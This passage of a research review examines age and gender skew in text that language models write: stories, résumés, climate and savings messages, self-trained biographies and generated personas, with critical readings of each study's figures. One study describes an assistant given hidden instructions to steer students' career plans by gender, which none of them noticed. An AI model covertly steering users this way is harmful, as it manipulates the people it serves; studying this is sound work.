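| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 68% | 58% | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 59% | 47% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 76% | 33% | 45% | 67% |

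Across the three models combined, 46% of older protagonists solved the story's central problem themselves, compared with 57% of younger ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from Llama. Llama is the oldest of the three models, and about 30 of its stories contained long, repetitive passages. In stories by Gemini and GPT-5, older protagonists were about as likely as younger ones to solve the problem themselves, and slightly less likely to get help.

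In all three models, protagonists solved their own problems most often when the prompt gave no age. The researchers did not test this difference. It may arise because naming an age group leads the model to write about difficulties it associates with that group, such as a first job or a confusing phone. If the models took "for an older adult" to describe the reader, that would also affect these comparisons, but not the default age.

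### Technology and work in other tests

*Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose only correct answer was that nobody could tell. One describes a pensioner and a high-school student discussing technology and asks which of them is up to date. GPT-3.5 made an assumption about age in 411 of 824 cases. Technology was the most common theme in the answers, with 175 stereotyped responses, of which 105 portrayed older people negatively and none portrayed younger people negatively. Because every question made the model compare two age groups, ordinary text probably contains fewer of these stereotypes.

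Chatbots can make similar assumptions about their users. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, interviewed five chatbots about fictional users. The chatbots often declined to guess a user's gender, citing the risk of bias, but readily guessed an age. They offered younger users "tips" and creative ideas, and older users "assistance", simpler features and health guidance. These interviews can't show how often chatbots do this, but they suggest developers have taken more care over gender than age.

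Work was the main exception to the negative portrayals. None of the 56 work-related stereotypes that Dewan and colleagues found were negative about older people. GPT-3.5 made the younger person a software engineer and the older one a lawyer, a senior executive or a human resources manager, though it sometimes portrayed the older person as retired.

*BiasLab* (2026) found that models' stated opinions lean in favour of older workers. All ten models it tested rejected the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger people. Their answers to the opposite statement were less firm, but nine of the ten still favoured older workers overall. Stated opinions can differ from the characters that models write. A model could favour hiring older workers when asked and still write employment stories mostly about people in their twenties.

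## Age and gender combined

A model can write about women and men equally often, and about younger and older people equally often, yet hardly ever write about an older woman. In this invented set of 100 stories, both separate counts are perfectly even:

| Main character | Under 40 | 40 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Men | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Counting gender and age separately would show no skew relative to an equal split. A developer who told the model to make half the characters women and half the characters 40 or over could get this collection.

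Counting all four combinations of age and gender reveals the problem, and so does comparing the ages of women and men. The age comparison should stay within a topic. If women are the main characters in most stories about first jobs and men are the main characters in most stories about retirement, the women will be younger on average across all the stories, even if women and men have the same average age within each topic.

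Most studies of generated text report gender and age separately. Mickel and colleagues found a small hint of a joint pattern in GPT-4o-mini's output, where "young" was among the words typical of female engineers. The most extensive evidence is in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025), which covers about 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as YouTube, IMDb and Google Images, along with nine language models. Some of its best-known findings apply only to the images.

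### Women and men in online images

The researchers' main collection was the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 kinds of person, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender of each face and placed its age in one of seven bands, from 0–11 to 75 and over. Women averaged 0.37 of a band younger than men. The bands differ in width, so this figure can't be converted into years.

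For pictures of celebrities, Guilbeault and colleagues could measure the age gap in years, using birth dates and the dates of the photographs. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These pictures may accurately reflect who becomes famous, and the researchers attribute the gap partly to hiring and status in the entertainment industry.

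#### Comparison with the census

The official US figures give women's and men's ages separately for five broad industries but not for single occupations, so the researchers grouped 867 occupations from their image searches into those industries. In Google Images, men were older than women in all five. In the official figures, women were older in three of the five (sales, services and production) every year from 2019 to 2023.

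The image averages weight every occupation in an industry equally, while common jobs dominate the official figures. This difference could change the size of the gap in any industry, but it is less likely to explain why men come out older in all of them.

According to the paper's abstract, the age gap is starkest for occupations with higher status and earnings. The researchers tested this only in Google Images, and the relationship is weak. The likelihood that men looked older than women correlated at 0.08 with people's ratings of an occupation's status, and at 0.11 with both an official prestige measure and median earnings. A correlation of 0.11 explains about 1% of the variation between occupations.

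The age gap in the images also correlated at 0.04 with the pay gap between men and women. That calculation counts the same occupations again for each census year. If each occupation counted only once, a correlation this small would not rule out chance.

#### The experiment with 459 people

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether image searches affect people's beliefs. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates. Each person gave estimates for 22 of 54 occupations.

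After uploading a picture of a woman, people gave ages 5.46 years lower than after uploading a picture of a man. This compares two kinds of picture, so it doesn't show how much searching changed anyone's beliefs. Relative to the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after a man's, a gap of only about 2.4 years. The paper says the 5.46-year gap holds occupation constant, but if so, the two gaps should be similar. The larger gap may partly reflect differences between occupations, since a search for fashion models probably produces more women, and younger people, than a search for professors.

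The control group already associated women with youth, giving ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought were mostly female than for those they thought were mostly male. This gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that searched for occupations. That difference is the best available estimate of what the search added, but participants chose which picture to upload, so someone who already imagined an older worker may have picked a picture of a man.

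The control group also gave an ideal age for a new employee in each occupation, and it was higher for occupations they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58). This group had not searched for pictures of workers, so the result reflects an existing preference rather than an effect of Google.

#### Reactions to the study

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), three experts largely accept the paper's findings. Communication researcher Marian Blanco Ruiz objects that the study doesn't consider how class and race combine with gender. Another expert points out that the census data and the participants were all American, and that the study doesn't establish how the bias gets from particular industries into AI models.

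Image searches themselves widen the perceived age gap by an estimated 0.84 years, not the 5.46 years the second expert gives. The expert also attributes to ChatGPT a pattern that the paper reports only for Google Images, in which women are made younger especially in high-status, high-income jobs.

### Age and gender in language models

The evidence on text has two parts, and in the first the models wrote nothing. Guilbeault and colleagues measured associations between words, using the lists of numbers with which models represent them. Each kind of person got two scores:

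gender score = distance to female words − distance to male words

age score = distance to words for youth − distance to words for older age

A title close to "he" and "man" gets a high gender score, and one close to "adult" and "elder" gets a high age score. GPT-2 Large represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it, so for this model the researchers used sets of 50 sentences, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl", instead of single words.

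Across the 3,495 kinds of person, GPT-2 Large's gender and age scores had a correlation of 0.87. The more male a title's associations were, the older they tended to be. Eight other models, from the simple Word2Vec to GPT-4, showed the same pattern. But in US labour statistics, the share of women in an occupation has no clear relationship with the median age of its workers (a correlation of −0.05 in 2023).

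This is good evidence that the models associate male titles with older age, but it compares titles with one another. If a model associates "judge" with men and old age, and "nurse" with women and youth, the correlation will be high even if the model would give female and male judges the same age. Some of the association may also come from rank, since the word list for older age in the simpler models included "senior", which describes high-ranking jobs as well as old people.

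#### ChatGPT's résumés

The second part does use generated text. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini, now several generations old, write résumés for 54 occupations. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills. Most of the prompts also named the applicant:

32 names × 54 occupations × 20 résumés = 34,560 résumés

Half the names were women's and half were men's. A name can suggest an age, as Margaret and Emily do, so the team used names that an earlier study had matched for perceived age, popularity and ethnicity.

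Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, a much smaller gap than in the celebrity pictures. The women had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. Résumés without a name fell in between, so the model made women younger than its default and men older. The gap didn't depend on the names, since men were also 1.3 years older than women in about 2,500 other résumés where the model chose the applicant's gender.

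The gap in experience is smaller than the gap in age, so the women seem to have shorter careers because they are younger. There is no sign that the model gave women less experience than men of the same age.

The researchers then had the same model score each résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, and faster for men. Each year of age appears to have added about 0.04 points more for a man than for a woman, or 1.6 points over 40 years. Older men had the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. Comparing only the average scores of women and men would partly hide both differences, as in the invented table.

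The model was scoring résumés that it had written itself, and it may have given the older men better qualifications. The researchers held the occupation and name constant but not the rest of the résumé, so these scores don't show that the model would score two otherwise identical applicants differently. Changing only the name on a finished résumé would show whether the model scores older men higher because of their gender or their qualifications.

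### Climate messages for different audiences

Advertisers and campaigners often choose an audience by gender and age together. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) tested how GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write for such audiences. The prompts asked for short messages supporting either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt named women or men and one of four age groups: 18–24, 25–44, 45–64 or 65 and over.

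The prompts without added context produced one message for each combination:

2 genders × 4 age groups × 2 positions = 16 messages per model

A second set added one of five US regions and a theme, such as the economy or patriotism. There were five themes for fossil fuels and six for clean energy:

2 genders × 4 age groups × 5 regions × 11 themes = 440 messages per model

#### Large ratios from a few words

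For the messages without context, Islam counted words from nine categories and calculated odds ratios. A value above 1 means that the category was more prominent in messages for men. These are four of the nine:

| Word category | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 4.03 | 1.44 | 4.20 |
| Professional | 1.15 | 0.43 | 3.58 |
| Ability | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| Personal (home and family) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

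An odds ratio of 4 sounds like a large difference, but each model wrote only eight short messages per gender. Suppose that the messages for men and those for women each contain 50 words from the nine categories, and that three of the men's words and none of the women's are agentic. Islam adds 1 to each count, which would give

odds ratio = (4/48) / (1/51) = 4.25

A single agentic word in the messages for women would cut this figure to 2.08. The gender differences in professional and ability words run in opposite directions in different models and could easily have arisen by chance. Personal words are more common in the messages for women in all three models, which is somewhat better evidence of a skew.

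The word lists also include words that name the audience. "Man", "guy" and "dude" are on the masculine list, "young" and "youth" are on the energy list, and "senior" is on the frailty list. A message that begins "Young adults" therefore counts as energetic even if the rest of it contains no energy words. This may contribute to the most extreme value in the study, an odds ratio of 18.7 for energy words in Mistral's messages to people aged 18 to 24.

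The age results from the messages without context are unusable because the table of odds ratios contradicts both itself and the paper's text. The table is supposed to compare each age group with the other three, but warmth is above 1 for all four groups in every model, and coldness is below 1 for all four. The four groups can't all use more warm words than the rest. The text says that warmth was highest for people aged 65 and over, but the table has higher values for those aged 45 to 64.

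#### Persuasive wording

The larger set of messages supports firmer conclusions. Islam scored these messages with an index of persuasive wording:

index = agency score + certainty score + 0.1 × number of commands

The agency score compares verbs that suggest control with verbs that suggest little control. The certainty score compares words such as "will" and "must" with hedges such as "might" and "could". All three models used more certain wording for men. The whole index was significantly higher for men in GPT-4o (0.56 for men and 0.33 for women) and Llama (0.12 and −0.01), but the difference in Mistral (0.23 and 0.17) was not significant.

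Some of the gap in certainty may arise because the index counts "can" as a hedge. One of Mistral's messages to women, "Together, we can power progress", got the lowest possible score for certainty, although most readers would take it as encouragement.

Age had no consistent effect on the index:

| Model | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
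| Llama 3.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o and Llama had their highest persuasion scores for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral for the oldest group. The abstract of Islam's first preprint reported higher persuasion scores for younger audiences, but the published version reports that age differences vary by model. But all three models wrote less formally for people aged 18 to 24 than for every older group.

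Islam also says in the published paper that added context amplifies the differences between audiences, but gives no direct comparison that could show this. Islam used different word measures for the messages with and without added context, and measured formality and persuasive wording only in those with it, because the other set was too small.

Every prompt named both a gender and an age, but the analysis treats the two separately, as Islam acknowledges. The larger set has 55 messages per model for each of the eight audiences. Comparing these messages could show, for instance, whether the difference in certainty between messages for women and men is larger at 65 than at 20.

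### When tailoring becomes stereotyping

In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 advertising slogans for savings products, 100 tailored to each of 17 audiences. Each prompt specified only one trait, so the study can't show how age and gender combine.

Its counts are also unreliable. In the published table, the count for women is four times the count for men in all four word categories, and the three age groups are always in the ratio 5:3:2. Real word counts would almost never be this regular. The table also shows more financial terms for women than for men, while the text reports the opposite.

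ChatGPT's example slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!", and its slogan for women was "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" The slogan for people aged 40 and over was about securing their "golden years".

Age can be a good reason to change a message about savings, because someone aged 22 has decades for the money to grow, while someone aged 64 may need it soon. The "golden years" slogan uses age poorly, because many people in their forties won't retire for another 20 years or more. Gender doesn't change the interest rate or the time until a saver needs the money, and the phrase "man-style" contains no information about the product.

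Part of the skew comes from the prompts. A request for a slogan "targeting a male individual" gives the model only the customer's gender, so almost anything the model adds will be a generalisation about men.

Differences in style are harder to judge than differences in facts. Younger readers may prefer the less formal messages models wrote for them, and an advertiser could test this by showing formal and informal versions to readers of different ages. Neither study measured whether tailored text worked better than general text. The case for varying certainty by gender is weaker. A solar panel that will lower a household's bills will do so whoever reads the message, so writing "will" for men and "might" for women would give them different information about the same product.

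Specifying both gender and age can also lead to a narrower stereotype than specifying either alone. One of Mistral's messages to men aged 65 and over told them that clean energy would save them money for "fishing trips", though a man's age and gender don't show whether he likes fishing. A prompt that specified a relevant fact, such as that the readers own their homes or live on a fixed income, would give the model a better reason to change the message. That message would also reach women and younger people in the same situation.

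## Generated text as training data

Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so a skew in that text could pass into the next model. Experiments confirm parts of this process, but most measured something other than the gender or age of the people a model writes about.

### How skew could pass into a new model

The simplest way for a model to pick up skew is to copy it from its training text. If the mechanic is a man in 90% of a collection of car repair stories, a model trained on them learns that "he" is the more likely pronoun for a mechanic. A model that learned these proportions exactly would reproduce the skew without increasing it.

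Rare combinations of gender, age and occupation can disappear by chance. Suppose a model makes the mechanic a woman over 60 in one story out of 200. A collection of 100 such stories has a 61% chance of containing no mechanic who is a woman over 60, and a model trained on that collection could learn the combination only from its earlier training. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found a more general loss of variety in the output of models trained on their own text. The size of the loss depended on the share of generated text in the training data.

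A skew can grow when one model's output becomes training data for the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse", a model that always chooses the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse". Adding as many new labels as old ones then raises the share of nurses in the training data from 67% to 83%. A model that instead chooses labels at random, in the proportions it learned, keeps the share at 67%. Chatbots normally sample their words too, but some of the models that wrote worker profiles still gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, which is closer to always choosing the likelier label.

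Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on this growth. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, and each round adds m human examples and k generated ones, then

total increase in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

The increase in skew is at most 2δ with equal numbers of human and generated examples, and at most 10δ when one example in ten is human. The proof assumes that new human examples keep the original mix. The limit applies only to the increase, so any skew already in the human text remains.

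Their experiments support the theory for image labels, where feedback greatly increased gender bias, and for toxic language. The same may happen to characters in stories, but that is an inference. The researchers who retrained models on biographies measured how well the models classified people or what salaries they recommended, and did not cover age.

### The fairness-collapse experiment

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions, but did not balance the genders within each profession.

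The researchers generated the new biographies in two ways. For seeded text, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography, so it wrote only about half of each text. For few-shot text, it received three human-written biographies as examples and wrote an entire new one.

They also compared two training regimes. In recursive training, the same model kept training on its newest output. In iterative training, the latest model wrote the text, but each round restarted training from the same earlier version. They trained a control model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

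#### The equal-opportunity gap

After each round, the model read human biographies and chose each person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. The equal-opportunity gap compares how often it was right for men and for women:

gap for a profession = share of men classified correctly − share of women classified correctly

If the model recognises 90% of male attorneys and 60% of female ones, the gap for attorneys is +30 points. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap across professions. Squaring removes the direction and gives large gaps more weight, so gaps of +30 and −10 produce an overall gap of 22.4.

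The table shows the overall gap in points, along with the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the model scored 42.1% at the start:

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
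| Iterative, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |

The published results have no margins of error, and swings of three or four points between rounds suggest that single figures are imprecise. The overall pattern is more convincing because all 20 measurements after training on generated text are above the starting value, and all four later measurements for the model trained only on human text are below it.

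In recursive training on seeded text, attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the average squared gender gap. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in favour of men, and the gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in favour of women.

Seeded biographies probably kept roughly the original mix of women and men, because the opening words often reveal the person's gender, as in "She received her BS degree". If so, the gap grew even though the mix hardly changed, and counting women and men would not have revealed it.

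#### Does bias grow before quality falls?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before the usual signs of a deteriorating model appear. This fits the first round on seeded text, in which the gap rose by 2.7 points in recursive training and 4.3 in iterative training while MMLU scores barely moved.

Later rounds are harder to interpret because MMLU scores also fell for the model trained only on human text. After four further rounds, that model scored 34.6%, and the model trained recursively on seeded text scored 33.8%. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from repeated training on short biographies, whether human-written or generated. The researchers also report that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, kept improving. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable.

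In recursive training on few-shot text, the gender gap peaked in round 2 and then returned almost to its starting value, while MMLU scores kept falling to 24.6%, about what random guessing would achieve. The gap probably narrowed because the model got worse, not because it became fairer. A model that always chose "attorney" over "paralegal" would be equally accurate for male and female attorneys, and the gap for attorneys did fall from 43.8 points in round 2 to 0.2 in round 5, as overall accuracy declined from 79% to 72%.

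The researchers also suggest that restarting the model in each round partly reduces the problem. That holds for seeded text, where the highest gap was 18.3 points instead of 20.4. For few-shot text, the iterative regime had higher peak and final gaps.

Other measures of bias gave different results as well. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a similar one. During recursive training on seeded text, the share of stereotypical choices rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but ended at 55.6%. The evidence for early growth in bias comes mainly from one measure in one model with half a billion parameters. Proskurina and colleagues note that much larger models may behave differently.

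### Mixed results in other models

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed human-written and generated biographies from six professions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on sets containing 0% to 50% generated text. Adding generated text made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's.

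The researchers repeated the process with new human biographies and 50% generated text in each round. The salaries that the model recommended rose for men and fell for women, even though the generated biographies in the training text were about women more often than men in most of the professions.

GPT-4o-mini changed in the opposite direction. After training on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, it recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. Li and colleagues suggest that its earlier post-training may explain the reversal, but they did not test this.

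In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied political bias with a clearer control. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on continuations of news articles. After three rounds of training on its own text, the model's share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71%, compared with 60% when it trained on human articles instead. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, which fits the idea that bias grows before quality declines. But a program that detects incoherent text gave the model a lower score after the first round, so the order depends on the measure of quality. In a different task, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard maths questions shrank.

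The main evidence against steady growth comes from Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They had Gemma 2 2B write five new instructions from each of 50 starting ones, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", then five from each of those, and so on for three rounds. They started with three levels of gender stereotyping and measured it in two ways:

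| Starting level | By similarity of meaning, start | After three rounds | By stereotypical word pairs, start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

By the first measure, the set that started at a low level rose and those that started higher fell, and the researchers conclude that the model tends towards its own typical level of 0.11 to 0.13. Three rounds are too few to establish this, since the set that started highest was still at 0.203. By the second measure, stereotyping rose or stayed about the same. The team never retrained the model, so the study shows what happens when a model keeps building on its own text but does not directly test what a new model would learn from that text.

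### When a model rewrites human text

Developers can also have a model rephrase human text instead of writing something new. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how this affects the writers' apparent identity. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, all now several generations old, rewrote texts by people whose traits were known. The researchers then used classifiers trained on the original texts to guess those traits.

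The texts for age and gender were speeches in the US Congress. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, describes the collection, which covers 710 speakers, and the neutral prompts, such as "Rephrase the following text". The rewritten speeches mostly kept their meaning, but the classifiers classed the speakers as older (d = 1.09) and more often male (d = 0.37) than they were.

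Cohen's d expresses a difference relative to how much the values vary:

d = difference between two averages / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But the 1.09 doesn't show how many years older the authors seemed, because the classifiers chose between broad age groups. The standard deviation also probably describes variation between repeated classifier runs, not between people, since the same test for empathy had about 6,700 cases but only 711 texts.

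The age classifier was weak even on the original speeches, where its F1 score was 0.351, compared with 0.244 for random guessing. On the rewritten speeches, its score fell to 0.260. A classifier this weak may default to one age group, which could account for part of the large age effect. The gender classifier was more reliable, scoring 0.694 on the original speeches and 0.623 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.495 for guessing, but the gender shift was much smaller.

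A corpus of text rewritten by language models might have a narrower range of styles, closer to those that classifiers associate with older men. In separate tests on stories and research abstracts, rewriting usually reduced the variation in writing complexity by about a fifth to a half. A model trained on such a corpus could learn the narrower style, though neither study included such training.

These results concern the apparent age and gender of a text's author, not those of the people in it. Rewriting can make the prose of a story about a 25-year-old woman more formal without changing the heroine. The results are therefore consistent with the young protagonists in generated stories. The researchers did not ask readers whether the authors seemed older.

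### When people write with an assistant

Text that people write with a chatbot may later enter training data as human text. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether an assistant's gender bias carries over into such writing. They asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, based on a short biography. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

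One group wrote without AI. A second used Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to suggest careers from the person's experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes. A third used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. The researchers measured agency as the share of sentences that Wan and Chang's classifier labelled agentic:

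| Assistance | Agency, essays about men | Agency, essays about women | Gap | Careers matching the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Deliberately biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

Essays about women written with the biased assistant had significantly less agentic language than those in the other two groups, while essays about men did not differ significantly. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence on their career suggestions no higher than the neutral group did.

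The neutral assistant had the smallest gap, but the study doesn't establish that it reduced stereotyping. Its results for women's agency and career choices did not differ significantly from those of students who wrote alone. Its users also recommended male-dominated careers for about 60% of both men and women, so their recommendations were similar for the two genders but still favored male-dominated careers.

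The study shows that a strong bias can carry over into students' essays, but it doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary assistant would contribute, because both versions had special instructions about gender. The effect on women's essays was clear even though each combination of assistance and gender had only about 20 essays and 89 of the 123 students were men. Hossain and colleagues also cite an earlier study of German peer reviews that found no measurable bias in either the assistant's suggestions or the students' texts.

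### Checks before training

A developer can start by counting gender and age together within each topic, since totals can hide opposite skews. A random sample of 400 stories per topic gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for a share near 50%. But a combination of gender and age that makes up 1% of the stories would appear only about four times, so rare groups need a larger sample or a targeted search. Counting doesn't improve the data by itself, and the biography experiments suggest that it can miss important differences. The developer should therefore also check how women and men are portrayed, for example by comparing their jobs, traits and actions.

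Developers can balance gender within each topic by removing stories or generating more. If 20 of 100 stories about car repair have a woman as the main character and the rest have a man, removing stories about men until the numbers match leaves only 40. Requesting more stories about women keeps all 100, but the new stories may have the stereotyped wording that models tend to use when a prompt specifies a woman.

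Another option is to pair each text with a gender-swapped copy, except where gender is essential to the content. Kattamuri and colleagues tested a version of this by adding prompts such as "male nurse" and "female engineer". A simple classifier trained on the resulting text had an average bias score of 0.018, compared with 0.207 without the pairs. Adding the same amount of neutral text instead didn't help. Removing the most stereotyped texts had inconsistent effects.

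This is promising but weak evidence for balancing. The score measures how strongly the classifier favours one gender, so balancing a set should lower it almost automatically. Without the pairs, the set that began with the most stereotypes scored 0.057 and the one with the fewest scored 0.424, which casts doubt on the score as a measure of stereotyping. The researchers did not train a language model on the balanced text.

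Keeping human text in the training data has more direct support, but mostly as a way to slow the growth of bias. In the experiment on political news, Wang and colleagues found that retaining the original human articles and earlier generated text slowed the shift to the right. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports that similar methods failed to stop such a shift in GPT-2. The pay gap in the biography experiment by Li and colleagues also widened, even though every round included new human text.

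The human text needs to be counted by topic in the same way as the generated text. In the human biographies that Proskurina and colleagues used for testing, about 93% of the dietitians were women and about 90% of the rappers were men. Keeping such text would preserve both the variety in how people write and those proportions, unless the developer sampled within each profession.

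## Generated personas and test sets as evaluation data

Invented people are also useful for evaluating models. A profile of a 74-year-old widow can serve as the user in a test conversation or as a stand-in for a survey respondent, and a large set of profiles can make test questions more varied. In each case, the mix of profiles determines which people the results describe.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the tests that draw on Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA's collections of invented people from ten countries. AMemGym tests an assistant's long-term memory with a pool of 100,000 personas, and ProactBench builds 198 dialogues from 50. The company APTO used the Japanese personas to simulate attacks involving elderly users. After safety training, the attack success rate on 100 prompts fell from 6% to 0%. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a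 true rate of up to about 3%, and the published figures don't separate elderly women from elderly men.

Many researchers don't state whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of about 60 papers, found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Half of the papers mentioned no sociodemographic attributes in their main text, so a reader can't tell whether the personas were skewed.

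### How skew changes a test score

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot's advice on personal finance with 200 generated users, few of whom are older women:

| Group | Test users | Share of test | Share of adults | Adequate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 90 | 45% | 35% | 81 (90%) |
| Men under 60 | 90 | 45% | 35% | 81 (90%) |
| Women 60 and over | 5 | 2.5% | 16% | 3 (60%) |
| Men 60 and over | 15 | 7.5% | 14% | 12 (80%) |

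The chatbot gave 177 adequate answers out of 200, a score of 88.5%. Reweighting counts each group in proportion to its share of the adult population instead:

0.35 × 90% + 0.35 × 90% + 0.16 × 60% + 0.14 × 80% = 83.8%

The answers are the same, but the score is nearly five points lower because the test included so few of the users the chatbot served worst.

The new score is fairer to older women but rests on only five of them. One more adequate answer in that group would raise it to 87.0%, and three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Unequal weights also make the whole result less precise, which a second version of the effective sample size can show:

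effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Each older woman now has a weight of 6.4 and each younger user a weight of 0.78, so the 200 conversations are about as informative as 109 with equal weights. Measuring how well the chatbot serves older women would require more conversations with them.

Quality checks can cause such a shortage even if the generator produced a balanced set. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can remove rare or dialect-specific cases. In one of their projects, on database queries, the checks rejected about 68% of the candidates. They recommend examining the rejected records as well as the accepted ones.

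### When the model chooses age and gender

The simplest way to make personas is to let a model invent everything about them. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) started with 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had given to a 24-question personality test for an earlier study. They gave each set to five models, asked each model to invent a matching person, including age and gender, and repeated this ten times.

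The average age was between 28 and 32, but the gender mix differed enormously:

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

All five models received the same answers, so these differences come from the models. Each model's mix also hardly changed between repetitions. A researcher who repeated a survey simulation with Llama 3.2 3B would get consistent results, but none of the simulated respondents would be women.

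The ages are harder to judge. In the earlier study, GPT-4o simulated a group of students who were 79% women and about 19 years old on average. The new personas were about ten years older than the students who answered the questionnaires, but far younger than the typical adult.

Personality also affected the personas' gender. Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to maximise psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being non-binary and suspect that the result reflects a harmful stereotype. A developer who varied personalities to make a test set more diverse could change its gender mix without noticing.

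A set of personas can be balanced by gender and still cover a narrow range of ages. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), 48% of the personas were women and 49% were men, but 67.7% were in their thirties and 31.0% in their forties. Only 0.2% were in their twenties, and at most about 1% were 50 or older.

Newer models are not reliably less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* measured 16 kinds of bias in 120,000 personas from 12 models. Overall, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini ranked among the most biased, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the least, even though GPT-5's nurse personas were more varied than GPT-4o's. Changing the prompt to reduce bias was not enough to fix the problem.

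### How added detail distorts simulated opinions

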